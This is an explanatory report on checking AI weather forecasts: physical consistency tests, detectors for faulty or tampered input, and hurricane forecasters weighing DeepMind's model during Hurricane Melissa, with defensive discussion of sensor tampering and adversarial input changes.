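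Kim suspects that noise from the generating process remains in the forecast. The team found the same flat spectrum in four versions of GenCast and in AIFS ENS, which also uses random noise. That fits Kim's explanation but doesn't prove it. Some of the fine detail that ECMWF has praised in AIFS ENS may therefore not be weather, although the study predates version 2 of that model.

GenCast has too much energy, so it would pass a test that looked only for missing energy. It often beats physics-based models on the usual scores, and the excess energy may not matter to someone who wants to know where a large storm will be next week. It would matter more to someone who uses GenCast's small-scale winds as input to a local model.

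### Using physical tests in training

Developers can also build such tests into a model's training. Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues (2025) did this in *FastNet* with a coarse AI model, on a grid of about one degree, from the Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute. They began with a version trained on squared error and then changed the loss function.

The first version had a fault that was clearest in the geostrophic wind. Maps of that wind for Storm Ciarán, which struck north-western Europe in November 2023, showed a honeycomb pattern that matched the mesh of points the network uses for its internal calculations. This pattern added false energy at small scales, which partly replaced the energy lost to smoothing. The spectral score for some variables therefore improved as the forecast went on, even though the forecast became less realistic. When the researchers left the smallest scales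 out of the score, it showed the steady loss of detail.

They removed the honeycomb pattern by including the slopes of the variables in the loss function from the start of training. This increased the squared error, and at long lead times the model put Storm Ciarán's centre too far west.

In another experiment, the researchers retrained FastNet with the loss function of Subich and colleagues, which scores the strength of features separately from their position. FastNet then predicted the peak winds of Hurricane Ian in 2022 better, though the pressure at the storm's centre was still too high. In three-day forecasts for the strongest winds of 2022, the squared-error version was more likely to combine pressure that was too low with wind that was too weak, which is inconsistent. The retrained version more often underestimated both the pressure drop and the wind, which is more consistent but still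 makes the storm too weak.

Squared error also weakens winds whose direction is uncertain. If the true wind is 20 m/s and the forecast direction is 30 degrees off, the squared error is smallest at a forecast speed of

20 × cos 30° ≈ 17.3 m/s.

The researchers therefore scored speed and direction separately, which brought the range of predicted speeds closer to the true one.

With all the changes combined, FastNet had about the same squared error as the original version but a much more realistic spectrum. The Met Office's *New research shows AI can produce trustworthy, physically realistic weather forecasts* reports that FastNet performs comparably to the agency's physics-based Global Model but is not yet operational. The comparison used ERA5, on which FastNet was trained, so it may somewhat favor FastNet.

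### The WMO workshop and model comparison

In October 2025 more than 200 experts met to discuss how to evaluate AI forecasts before weather services rely on them. Environment and Climate Change Canada hosted the meeting, and two working groups linked to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather, organised it. WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025) reports that a central concern was the training of AI models on scores that meteorologists used to apply only to finished forecasts, because a weakness in a score can then carry over to the model. Training on some scores makes forecasts too smooth, and training on others produces too much rain. The experts saw a need for practical tools that detect physically inconsistent forecasts.

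After the workshop, researchers agreed on a plan for evaluating the forecasts in WP-MIP, a WMO-supported comparison of weather models that began in late 2024. By July 2026, 11 centres had contributed 42 sets of forecasts (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026, *WP-MIP*). The main sets contain 122 ten-day forecasts from 2024, a year chosen to avoid the AI models' training data. Centres can start a model from both their own analysis and ECMWF's, which helps evaluators tell whether a good forecast comes from the model or from its starting state.

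The first results show the same trade-off between accuracy and detail. At day ten, all six AI models had too little wind energy in features smaller than about 2,000 km. The China Meteorological Administration's model was by far the smoothest, losing energy in features smaller than about 8,000 km, but it had the smallest temperature errors after day seven. Its training included forecasts up to ten days ahead, which favours predicting an average of the possible outcomes. DWD's AI model, trained only on single three-hour steps, kept the most detail of the six, but its errors grew faster.

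Hybrids such as Canada's kept much more detail than the AI models that steer them. Their temperature errors were 0.1 to 0.2 °C larger, apparently because of the double penalty. Physics-based models had faults too. The one from Brazil's CPTEC lost energy over a wide range of scales and cooled as the forecast went on.

WP-MIP uses analyses from five centres as references, so that no model benefits from being compared only with its own analysis. These first results cover only standard scores and energy spectra. Planned work includes tests of energy budgets and a trial in which operational meteorologists judge rainfall forecasts without knowing which model made them. The archive contains no ensembles, so researchers can't use it to check how widespread GenCast's kind of noise is.

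### Live checks and approval tests

Most of these tests could run on every forecast before publication. Kasteleyn and colleagues needed between 5 and 22 hours per model to process the whole year on 16 processor cores, or about one to four minutes per ten-day forecast. Live checks also need a different comparison, which is a harder problem, because the reanalysis for next week doesn't exist yet.

| Test | Possible comparison for a live forecast |
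|---|---|
| Dry air | Mass at the start of the forecast |
| Water and energy | The model's usual drift for the season, or a physics-based forecast |
| Energy spectrum | The starting analysis, and the model's usual spectrum for that lead time |
| Geostrophic and hydrostatic balance | The model's usual imbalance for that lead time |
| Lapse rate | A limit near 9.8 °C per km, beyond which dry air overturns |

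The lapse-rate check would have to exclude high mountains, where the 850 hPa level is below ground. For the other tests, a service could base its limits on the model's past forecasts. A limit of 0.001 per cent a day on dry-air drift would reject a typical GraphCast forecast, whereas a limit based on GraphCast's usual loss of dry air would flag only abnormal forecasts.

Global figures can hide a local imbalance. A storm 1,000 km across covers about 0.15 per cent of the Earth's surface, so even a bad mismatch between its wind and pressure would barely change the worldwide imbalance. A live check should therefore divide the map into regions and report the one with the largest imbalance.

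None of the nine tests uses rainfall, so they would miss rain from a clear sky. They could also pass a forecast hurricane that is well balanced but far too weak. Kasteleyn and colleagues warn that relying on the tests alone could create a false sense of security, and they recommend expert oversight as well. *Every Fixed Metric Has a Blind Spot* (2026) proposes training a neural network to judge how realistic a forecast is, instead of using fixed formulas. Its network uses only temperature, wind and sea-level pressure on a coarse grid, so it would also miss rain from a clear sky.

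Other tests need many past cases, so they are better suited to approving a model before use. They include comparing the model with several references, trying different thresholds, and studying wind and pressure errors in a year's strongest storms. Approval is also the time to decide how much smoothing is acceptable, because GraphCast smooths every long forecast and a live smoothing alarm set to its usual behaviour would never go off.

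## Detecting faulty, tampered or unfamiliar input

The tests in PhysMetrics.Weather check a forecast after a model has made it, but a weather service can also check the starting state that goes into the model. If a broken sensor or a tampered thermometer puts a false value there, a neural network will usually still produce a normal-looking forecast. *Diverging Flows* (Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret, 2026) describes a model that scores how unfamiliar its input is while it makes the forecast. When tested on ERA5 temperature maps with impossible warm spots added, the model missed 1.6 per cent of them. At that setting, it also raises a false alarm for about one normal input in 20, and the test doesn't show whether it can tell a false warm spot from real record heat.

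### An impossible warm spot

The model forecasts surface temperature six hours ahead on a map of 64 by 64 points, using only the current temperatures. To make faulty input, the researchers added a patch of heat to real ERA5 maps, in a region that has always been cold. They borrowed this test from a 2024 study by Chan, Molina and Metzler. The altered map still looks like a temperature map, and its warmest values may be normal in other regions, so a simple temperature limit could miss the fault.

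Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions, which give similar outputs for similar inputs. This helps a model forecast from weather that doesn't exactly match its training data, but it also means that the model treats an impossible input much like the nearest possible one. Tsakonas and colleagues imagine an electricity grid that relies on AI forecasts to balance supply and demand. In their scenario, a satellite sensor fails, the model turns the bad readings into a convincing but false storm forecast, and the grid takes emergency measures in response.

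### Bending the path

Diverging Flows is a variation on flow matching, a way of training networks to generate images or maps. The model starts from a map of random noise, x₀, and changes it step by step into a forecast, x₁, guided by the current weather. During training, a program mixes the noise with the true outcome:

xₜ = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁,

where t runs from 0 to 1. The network learns to predict the movement from noise to outcome, x₁ − x₀. This is the same at every t, so a well-trained model moves from noise to forecast in a nearly straight line.

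An ordinary flow-matching model does this for impossible input too, so its path gives no warning. Tsakonas and colleagues train theirs to take a bent path instead. For each real input, a program looks for a small change, of at most about 10 °C at any point, that makes the network's error as large as possible. The loss function then includes the penalty

max(0, e_real − e_altered + m),

where the two e's are the network's errors for the real and the altered input. The penalty disappears once the altered input's error is larger by the margin m. A similar penalty applies to the direction of movement.

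When the trained model makes a forecast, the program adds up how far the path strays from a straight line between its start and end. In this invented example for one grid point, the path starts at 0 and ends at 1 in the model's internal units.

| Progress along the path | Straight line | Path for familiar input | Path for impossible input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Half | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
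| Three quarters | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Total distance from the line | | 0.02 | 1.10 |

Both paths end at the same value, so the final map alone would not reveal the fault. The score takes almost no extra computation because the model has to follow the path anyway. Training takes longer because the program has to search for altered inputs.

### Comparison with an ensemble

The researchers measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen faulty input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Diverging Flows reached 0.991, while in the first version of the paper an ordinary flow-matching model scored by the same path measure reached 0.601, so most of the improvement over guessing comes from the special training.

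An ensemble of three flow-matching models, trained from different random weights, reached 0.863 using the variance among their forecasts as the score. A larger ensemble might have done better, though three models already triple the computing needed for each forecast. Disagreement is a useful sign, but models trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong forecast, as the FourCastNet networks did for strong hurricanes.

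DiffPath, an existing detector that analyses the paths of a separately trained model, reached 0.993 in its best form. The advantage of Diverging Flows is therefore that it needs no second model, not that it is more accurate. A separate detector could be more practical for a service that already runs AIFS or GraphCast, because Diverging Flows has to be part of the forecast model from the start of training.

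The result also depended heavily on the settings. When the researchers varied them one at a time, AUROC ranged from 0.64 to above 0.99. The lowest value came from allowing changes of up to 83 °C in the altered inputs, which made them too obviously wrong to teach the network the limits of normal weather. A service would need examples of faults to find good settings, so it couldn't tune them for faults it hasn't anticipated.

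The test also used small maps of 4,096 temperatures each, whereas GraphCast works with about 86 million values. A detector that receives only surface temperature could not have detected the change in soil moisture that made AIFS predict rain from clear skies.

### Setting the alarm with conformal prediction

A score becomes an alarm only when somebody chooses a threshold. Tsakonas and colleagues use conformal prediction, which sets the threshold from cases known to be good:

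1. Set aside M good cases that the model did not train on. The researchers set aside 10 per cent of their data.
2. Score each case and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, α.
4. Calculate (M + 1)(1 − α), round it up, and use the score at that position as the threshold.
5. Flag any new input with a higher score.

With 99 good cases and α at 5 per cent, the threshold is the 95th score, because 100 × 0.95 = 95. If a new, normal input comes from the same kind of weather as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, which has a 5 per cent chance of happening.

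This argument works for any score, even a useless one that would raise false alarms for 5 per cent of normal inputs but miss about 95 per cent of faulty ones. In a test on artificial data, ordinary flow matching did about that badly.

The 1.6 per cent is the share of warm-spot inputs that the detector accepted as normal. Tsakonas and colleagues call it a "false positive rate" because they count acceptance as the positive result. It is not the false-alarm rate, which they set at 5 per cent.

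### When new weather differs from the calibration cases

The 5 per cent false-alarm rate holds only if the new inputs and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Weather doesn't fully meet this condition. Each forecast's starting state resembles the next, so an unusual weather pattern could set off alarms for several days, then none for weeks. The rate is also an average, so a detector could raise false alarms for 20 per cent of inputs in summer and none in the other seasons, and still average 5 per cent.

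Climate change is a greater problem because it steadily moves the weather away from the calibration cases. If the scores follow a bell curve and their average rises by a little over a third of a standard deviation, a threshold that used to flag 5 per cent of normal inputs will flag 10 per cent. An upgrade to the system that produces the starting state can cause a similar shift suddenly.

A service can recalibrate its detector with recent cases, but it first has to be sure that those cases are good. If a sensor has been drifting for a year, the recent data already contain its error, and recalibrating would raise the threshold until the detector accepts the error.

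### Seventy-three false alarms a year

A model that runs four times a day makes 1,460 forecasts a year. If a detector checks the input to each forecast and has a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, it will raise about 73 false alarms. Suppose three of the year's inputs contain real faults and the detector catches all three, as it probably would if it misses only 1.6 per cent of faults. Then 3 of 76 alarms are real, or about 4 per cent.

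Lowering the false-alarm rate helps, but it requires more calibration cases.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real, if the detector catches all three faults | Fewest calibration cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73 | 4% | 19 |
| 1% | 15 | 17% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 1 or 2 | about 67% | 999 |

The lower rates also require a higher threshold, which lets more faults through. The detector may therefore no longer catch all three.

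How many false alarms a service can accept depends on how it responds to alarms. If every alarm cancelled a forecast, the service would lose a forecast to a false alarm about every five days. If each alarm instead led a meteorologist to check the input for five minutes, the false ones would take about six hours a year. That is little time, but a meteorologist who has dismissed 24 false alarms in a row may not look carefully at the next alarm.

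### Real events that resemble faults

Input can look unfamiliar because the weather itself is unprecedented. A false alarm does the most harm then, because people need the forecast more than usual and rejecting the input would deprive them of it. Tsakonas and colleagues compared artificial warm spots with ordinary ERA5 maps, so their results don't show how the detector would score a real heat record. A forecasting service also can't treat every record as suspicious. Wessel and colleagues counted more than 600,000 heat records over land in ERA5 for 2022, so most starting states that year probably contained some.

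*PhysXAI* (Mahapatra and Raj, 2026) warns that anomaly detectors may confuse physically implausible states with rare but valid extremes. It cites only a placeholder reference for this, but the reasoning is sound. Its proposed detector would look for violations of physical laws instead of unfamiliar weather. Even a very rare heatwave obeys those laws, but a fault often breaks them. For example, a fault that warmed the air between 850 and 500 hPa by 10 °C without changing the heights of those levels would leave the layer about 150 metres too thin for its temperature.

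PhysXAI applies to forecasts, although a service could calculate many of the same violations for a starting state. Let r be the size of a violation and e the forecast's error. Mahapatra and Raj call a forecast a physical hallucination if, for at least one law,

r > θ and e < δ, or r > Θ.

The lower limit θ is the 95th percentile of r in physically consistent data such as reanalysis, the upper limit Θ is the 99.9th percentile, and δ is the model's median error. The definition therefore includes any forecast that severely violates physics, and accurate forecasts that are moderately inconsistent with it.

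Only the rule r > Θ could work on a live forecast, because nobody knows the error e until the weather has happened. Θ is a percentile, so for each law one in every 1,000 reanalysis states exceeds it. These may well include the most violent storms, in which wind and pressure are furthest from balance. PhysXAI would probably be safer than an unfamiliarity detector for real heatwaves, but it might still reject real hurricanes.

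The paper's contribution is so far theoretical. It includes detection scores, but Mahapatra and Raj state in the checklist that the results are still to be generated, and in the conclusion they call the evaluation "planned". The scores are therefore not evidence that the detector works. Their mathematical argument for the design also relies on the assumption that each fault violates mainly one law at a time. They acknowledge that violations can occur together and plan to measure how much this matters.

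### A suspicious thermometer in Paris

On the evening of 15 April 2026, the thermometer at Paris's Charles de Gaulle airport rose from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes, while the humidity fell sharply. The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets* reports an earlier jump of 4 °C on 6 April. Each spike set the day's highest temperature, which decided bets on the website Polymarket. People had bet about $1.4 million on the two days' temperatures, and one trader made more than $21,000 on the second day's. Météo-France, the French weather service, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering.

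Members of Infoclimat, a French weather association, had noticed the spikes and alerted Météo-France, according to *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026). Some users of the association's forum suggested that a battery-powered hairdryer had caused them. Nobody had confirmed the cause by 23 April, and the press reports mention no effect on any weather forecast.

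A test of physical consistency might not have caught this. A heater warms the air around the sensor, and relative humidity falls when air warms without gaining moisture, so the temperature and humidity readings would be consistent with each other. The better clue was that no neighbouring station recorded similar changes, as Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026) reports.

A program can make this comparison automatically. Suppose three nearby stations average 16.8 °C, and the airport is usually 0.2 °C warmer than that average, with a standard deviation of 0.7 °C in the difference. The expected airport reading is 17.0 °C, so a reading of 21.9 °C is seven standard deviations too high. The disagreement rule for two forecast models uses the same calculation.

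A flagged reading doesn't prove tampering, because a thunderstorm can change the temperature at one station by several degrees within minutes. But a storm would also affect the wind and appear on radar. Comparing a station with its neighbours works poorly at sea and near the poles, where the nearest station may be hundreds of kilometres away, and it would fail if someone tampered with several neighbouring stations at once.

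Fences and cameras make physical access harder, and a second thermometer some distance away would make it harder to fool the station with a heater. Polymarket responded by switching to another airport, Le Bourget. Critics quoted by Ta Nea pointed out that the bets still depend on a single source. Using the median of several stations would have left much less to gain from heating one of them.

### Quality control in the starting state

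A false reading also has to get through quality control before it can affect a forecast that starts from an analysis. Forecasting centres compare each observation, y, with the value b that a short earlier forecast gives for the same place and time. A simple rule rejects the observation if

|y − b| > k √(σ_b² + σ_o²),

where σ_b and σ_o are the typical errors of the forecast and the instrument, and k sets how strict the rule is. If both errors are 1 °C and k is 3, the limit is about 4.2 °C. With a forecast of 17 °C, the rule would reject a reading of 21.9 °C.

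It would accept a reading of 20 °C, but the analysis would not simply adopt that value. With only one observation, the best estimate is

b + (y − b) × σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_o²) = 17 + 3 × 0.5 = 18.5 °C.

Correct readings from nearby stations would bring the estimate closer to 17 °C. Operational systems are much more complex, but they also weigh each observation against a forecast and other data, which limits how much one tampered station can shift the estimate.

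Quality control can also reject correct readings. If the short forecast gives 36 °C and a thermometer correctly reads 41 °C, this rule discards the reading, which leaves the analysis too cool for every model that starts from it. Meteorologists should therefore be able to see the rejected readings. If the rule rejects five neighbouring thermometers for being too warm, the forecast is more likely to be wrong than all five instruments.

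### Changes too small to notice

A skilled attacker might make changes small enough to pass these checks. *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems* (Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic, 2026), a white paper that the company Eviden wrote for ECMWF, summarises research on GenCast. In that research, small changes to the input made the model forecast extreme weather that was not coming or miss extreme weather that was. The researchers claim that the changes look like ordinary measurement noise and that altering a few measurements, such as those from a single satellite, is enough. These changes are much subtler than an impossible warm spot, so the 1.6 per cent figure for Diverging Flows does not apply to them.

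According to Mahendran and colleagues, nobody has seen such an attack outside theoretical settings. An attacker would need considerable expertise, full knowledge of the model and a way into protected data. Knowledge of the model is the easiest to get, because many leading AI weather models are public. Tampering with training data is less practical, because it would affect only models trained later and the ERA5 dataset is so well documented that alterations would be easy to detect.

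Physics-based models are also sensitive to small changes in their input, but finding harmful changes takes so much time and computation that Mahendran and colleagues consider it unfeasible. This is another reason to keep a physics-based forecast for comparison. A change designed to mislead an AI model would probably not mislead a physics-based one in the same way, so the two forecasts might differ enough to trigger a warning.

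The white paper recommends controlling who can access the data, encrypting it, and monitoring it for outliers and for differences from earlier states and other stations. Monitoring may not catch a carefully disguised change, but it limits how much an attacker can alter. Running several models could also help, because the attacker would have to find one change that misleads most of them. Weather services can also hire people to attack their systems and look for weaknesses before real attackers find them.

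Developers of image-recognition systems also defend against altered images by training the network on them with the correct labels, so that it learns to ignore the alterations. This works less well for weather, because a small difference in the atmosphere can lead to a very different real outcome a week later. A model trained to ignore small differences may produce smoother forecasts and miss real extremes. Mahendran and colleagues therefore advise using such training only for specific weaknesses, where a change that should hardly matter greatly alters the model's output.

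ECMWF's prototype that forecasts directly from observations uses no analysis, so its developers would have to provide the quality control separately. But because its inputs are the readings themselves, it should be easier to trace a strange forecast back to the instrument responsible.

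## Hurricane forecasters working with AI guidance

Automatic checks can flag a suspicious input or forecast, but people still have to decide what to tell the public. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) does this for hurricanes in the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, and updates its forecast for each active storm every six hours. In 2025 its forecasters used AI weather models in live operations for the first time. The best, a Google DeepMind hurricane model, predicted the paths of Atlantic storms better than the forecasters did up to three days ahead, and predicted the storms' winds about as well. During Hurricane Melissa the forecasters gave this model a lot of weight, and they forecast a Category 4 hurricane near Jamaica while Melissa was still a weak tropical storm.

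Forecasters' interest in AI had grown after Hurricane Lee in 2023, the storm whose strengthening the retrained FourCastNet missed. Scientific American's *AI Weather Forecasting Can't Replace Humans* (2024) reports that GraphCast correctly showed Lee heading for Canada rather than New England about nine days ahead, three days before traditional models settled on that path. One good forecast could be luck, and the NHC adopted AI more cautiously. The Center and its partners tested AI tools before using any of them for operational decisions, then added them to the guidance during 2025 as forecasters gained experience (National Weather Service, 2026).

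DeepMind's hurricane model produces an ensemble of 50 forecasts. Google's engineers worked closely with scientists from the NHC and Colorado State University to develop it, Michigan Public (2025) reports. They trained it on past global weather and 45 years of tropical cyclone records, according to Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025). The cyclone records probably help with wind speed, because the ERA5 reanalysis shows many strong hurricanes as weaker than they were. ECMWF's AI model also did very well on storm paths in 2025 but had basically no skill at predicting strength, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026).

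### Errors in the 2025 season

After each season the NHC scores its forecasts against the "best track", its reconstruction of where each storm went and how strong it was. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the average errors for 2025, with every model scored on the same set of forecasts. The table gives its Atlantic figures, converted to kilometres.

| | Track error (km), 1 day | 3 days | 5 days | Wind error (km/h), 1 day | 3 days | 5 days |
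|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 58 | 151 | 312 | 17 | 27 | 38 |
| DeepMind | 49 | 123 | 321 | 17 | 27 | 41 |
| HCCA | 58 | 162 | 301 | 17 | 33 | 39 |
| HAFS-A | 84 | 198 | 334 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| ECMWF, physics-based | 70 | 190 | 323 | 27 | 55 | 65 |
| GFS | 85 | 238 | 671 | 24 | 48 | 60 |
| Baseline | 164 | 544 | 794 | 25 | 57 | 69 |

HCCA is a consensus that combines several models and corrects for their past biases. HAFS-A is a physics-based model built for hurricanes. The baseline uses the storm's recent behaviour and that of past storms, but not the current state of the atmosphere.

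Three days ahead, DeepMind's track error was 18 per cent smaller than the official one. Cangialosi and colleagues call the advantage slight because they compare skill, the percentage by which a forecast improves on the baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error.

At three days this gives 77 per cent for DeepMind and 72 per cent for the official forecast. The gap is 28 km, which can matter to a town near the edge of the worst winds, though it looks small on this scale because both were far better than the baseline. The official forecast's 9 km lead at five days is less meaningful, because it rests on 59 forecasts, many of them made a few hours apart for the same storm.

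Whether a model uses AI or physics only partly explains how well it forecast wind speed. ECMWF's physics-based model did worse than the baseline up to two and a half days ahead and only slightly better after that, but HAFS-A, which is also physics-based, came fairly close to DeepMind. Global physics-based models have grids too coarse to represent the small core of a hurricane well.

In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's four-day track error was 27 per cent smaller than the official forecast's. But the official forecast had smaller wind errors at every lead time, and DeepMind's three-day wind error was 23 per cent larger.

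The NHC has not yet published its verification for 2026. Preliminary figures through 6 September from James Franklin, a former branch chief there, show that DeepMind's model forecast storm tracks more accurately than all other public models and the official forecast, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). These figures leave out much of the season. In 2025, about 70 per cent of Atlantic hurricane activity came after 10 September.

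### How forecasters review a model run

Forecasters have about three hours to prepare each forecast. A forecast based on conditions at 12:00 UTC goes out at 15:00, but the GFS run for 12:00 is not ready until about 16:00. Forecasters therefore use the previous run, after a program adjusts it to match the storm's observed position and strength. This adjustment can't fix errors in the model's representation of the storm's structure or surroundings.

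To find such errors, forecasters compare the run with new observations, especially from aircraft that fly through the storm. They also compare it with other models and with the same model's previous run. A forecast may still be right if it differs from all the others or changes suddenly between runs, but either is a reason to be less certain of it and to look for a cause.

Forecasters also check whether the predicted weather is physically plausible. For example, a tropical storm usually can't strengthen quickly while its circulation tilts with height. If a model shows a tilted storm doing so within hours, the forecaster needs a reason to believe it.

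With a physics-based model, a meteorologist can often trace the reason for a forecast. In 2012, ECMWF's model predicted that Hurricane Sandy would turn into the US coast, but NOAA's did not. Forecasters examined both and found that ECMWF's had represented the storm's spin better, according to Scientific American. They can't read such an explanation from an AI model's weights, although researchers have begun to identify patterns inside GraphCast that correspond to storms.

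An obviously unphysical result can make forecasters distrust a model altogether. *Winter Precipitation Type Diagnosis and Uncertainty Quantification* (Becker, Gagne and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that estimates the chances of rain, snow, freezing rain and ice pellets. When trained on unfiltered reports from the public, the network gave a substantial chance of frozen precipitation even when the air near the ground was well above freezing. Forecasters indicated that this would limit their trust in it. Their distrust was useful because it pointed to a real fault, and the researchers then removed physically implausible reports from the training data.

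The Met Office's chief AI officer, Kirstine Dale, also sees a need for people to interpret unprecedented events and validate results, according to Tech Monitor. Government Transformation's *Case study* explains that machine learning models have no inherent understanding of meteorology, so somebody has to make sure their predictions are coherent.

### Hurricane Melissa

Melissa became a tropical storm in the Caribbean on 21 October 2025. The winds steering it were weak, so the models forecast very different tracks. The National Hurricane Center publishes a discussion with each forecast, explaining the forecasters' reasoning. *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 1* (2025) describes the GFS moving the storm north-east, while other models made it stall or drift west. The forecasters put the official track between DeepMind's ensemble mean and the HCCA consensus. They expected the storm to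 strengthen slowly, with winds reaching 130 km/h after five days.

Early the next day, aircraft data showed that the storm's centre had re-formed further north-east. The National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 4* (2025) linked the disagreement between models to the storm's structure. Models that began with a stronger storm generally moved it north-east, while those in which the storm tilted with height generally kept it further west. The forecaster called the forecast extremely uncertain and shifted the predicted track slightly west.

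Later that morning, DeepMind's ensemble mean also showed Melissa moving north-east, and many ensemble members showed it reaching Hispaniola, the island shared by Haiti and the Dominican Republic. The forecasters instead leaned slightly towards the slower drift in ECMWF's forecast. They were right not to follow the AI model, because Melissa went west and then hit Jamaica.

On 23 October, DeepMind's morning forecast took Tropical Storm Melissa across Jamaica, but its next run moved the track abruptly south-west, close to ECMWF's. Two HAFS models shifted further north and east. The official track moved only slightly south, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 10* (2025).

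The forecasters followed DeepMind more readily on strength. All 50 members showed a major hurricane, meaning Category 3 or higher, and the official forecast rose to Category 4. Melissa's winds were then only 75 km/h, and part of its low-level centre lay outside the main storm clouds. The forecasters also relied on other evidence. The sea was at 30 to 31 °C, they expected the winds tilting the storm to ease, and some physics-based hurricane models predicted an even stronger storm.

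In every member of DeepMind's 24 October ensemble forecast, Melissa reached at least Category 4, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 13* (2025). The official track forecast that morning put Melissa near western Jamaica four days later, and NOAA found that this position was off by only 11 nautical miles (20 km).

By 25 October, about 40 of the 50 ensemble members reached Category 5. Forecaster Philippe Papin wrote in the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17* (2025) that he was "not ready to forecast that intensity yet" because the track was uncertain. He forecast a peak of 250 km/h, just short of Category 5.

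| Forecast issued (local time) | Wind at the time (km/h) | Wind forecast for 27 October (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October, 5 am | 85 | 165 |
| 23 October, 5 pm | 75 | 230 |
| 24 October, 11 am | 75 | 230 |
| 25 October, 11 am | 110 | 250 |

Between the first two forecasts in the table, Melissa weakened slightly, while its forecast wind speed for 27 October rose by 65 km/h. Early on 27 October, aircraft measurements put its winds at about 260 km/h, which made it a Category 5 hurricane (National Hurricane Center, *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 24*, 2025).

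Papin's forecast was close to DeepMind's ensemble mean, which can understate a peak that most members predict. For example, if two members both peak at 260 km/h but on different days, their mean stays below 260 km/h.

| | Sunday | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A (km/h) | 200 | 260 | 200 |
| Member B (km/h) | 170 | 200 | 260 |
| Mean (km/h) | 185 | 230 | 230 |

Both ensemble members show a Category 5 hurricane, but their mean never exceeds Category 4. When a storm's timing is uncertain, averaging lowers its peak intensity, much as minimizing squared error blurs a storm whose position is uncertain. A forecaster who wants to know how strong the storm may get should therefore look at each member's peak as well as the mean.

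Melissa struck south-western Jamaica on 28 October with estimated winds of 295 km/h, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Tropical Cyclone Update* (2025). That was 45 km/h above the highest wind in Papin's forecast three days earlier. In the text of that forecast, he mentioned Category 5 as a possibility and urged people in Jamaica to finish all preparations that day.

NOAA rates DeepMind's track forecasts for Melissa overall as comparable to or slightly better than the official ones. Gizmodo's *This AI Aced Hurricane Season in 2025* reports that the GFS kept turning the storm out to sea and that its average five-day error exceeded 800 km. Papin had correctly discounted the GFS as an outlier, but four months later it gave the most consistent early warning of the New York blizzard. A model's poor record justifies giving its outlying forecasts less weight, but forecasters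 still have reason to ask why they differ.

### Do human changes improve a good AI forecast?

The season's averages can't answer this directly, because the official forecast is not simply DeepMind's forecast with corrections. A better comparison is with a fixed rule. In the Melissa discussions, forecasters often put the track between DeepMind and HCCA, so suppose a program had always used the midpoint. If one forecast is wrong by a kilometres and the other by b, the midpoint is wrong by at most

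(a + b) / 2.

The same limit applies to the averages. At two days, DeepMind's average error in the Atlantic was 77 km and HCCA's was 97 km, so the midpoint's would have been at most 87 km, compared with 91 km for the official forecast. At three days, the midpoint's average error would have been at most 143 km, compared with 151 km for the official forecast. The midpoint would have been more accurate than the official forecast at every lead time except four days, where the limit is slightly above the official error and the midpoint could have been more or less accurate.

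By this measure, human judgement made Atlantic track forecasts slightly worse on average. But nobody knew in June that DeepMind's new model would do so well, so forecasters had good reason to give it limited weight at first. Cangialosi and colleagues also note that output from some AI models did not always arrive in time for routine use.

The evidence on wind speed is more favourable to the forecasters. They beat DeepMind at every lead time in the eastern Pacific, and at 12 hours in the Atlantic. They have also done well at rapid intensification, an increase in a storm's winds of at least 30 knots (about 55 km/h) in 24 hours. The NHC measures this with the critical success index:

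CSI = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms).

A forecaster with 10 hits, 5 misses and 5 false alarms would score 0.5. From 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts scored higher than the models in both ocean basins. But DeepMind's hurricane model only became available in 2025, so this mainly shows that forecasters did better than older guidance.

The official track also changed less from one forecast to the next than the tracks from the GFS, ECMWF's physics-based model and HCCA over the same three years. This steadiness helps people planning an evacuation, and average error does not measure it. But it can also delay a necessary change. On 22 October, the forecaster kept Melissa's five-day wind forecast below the model consensus, partly to avoid too large a jump from the previous forecast. The consensus was more accurate.

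Expert meteorologists at the Met Office will continue to fine-tune forecast details, according to its *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts*. The hurricane results suggest scoring their changes separately for each variable. A service could store the AI forecast, the forecaster's version and the outcome, then stop making the kinds of change that usually add error. It should review rare, dangerous cases separately, because a forecaster who makes many small mistakes may still prevent a very large one.

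### The risk of over-reliance

Over-reliance on automation, or automation bias, means accepting a computer's answer without checking it enough. Agreement within an ensemble can encourage this, even though all the members can be wrong together. All 255 forecasts in the FourCastNet experiment missed Hurricane Lee's strengthening, whereas all 50 DeepMind members correctly predicted that Melissa would become a major hurricane. On 23 October, the warm sea and the physics-based hurricane models were better reasons to trust DeepMind's forecast than the agreement among its members.

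ECMWF's AI and physics-based models may have shared a weakness during Hurricane Melissa, because they start from the same analysis. ECMWF has asked whether the storm was too small for its system to represent properly, even with plenty of aircraft data.

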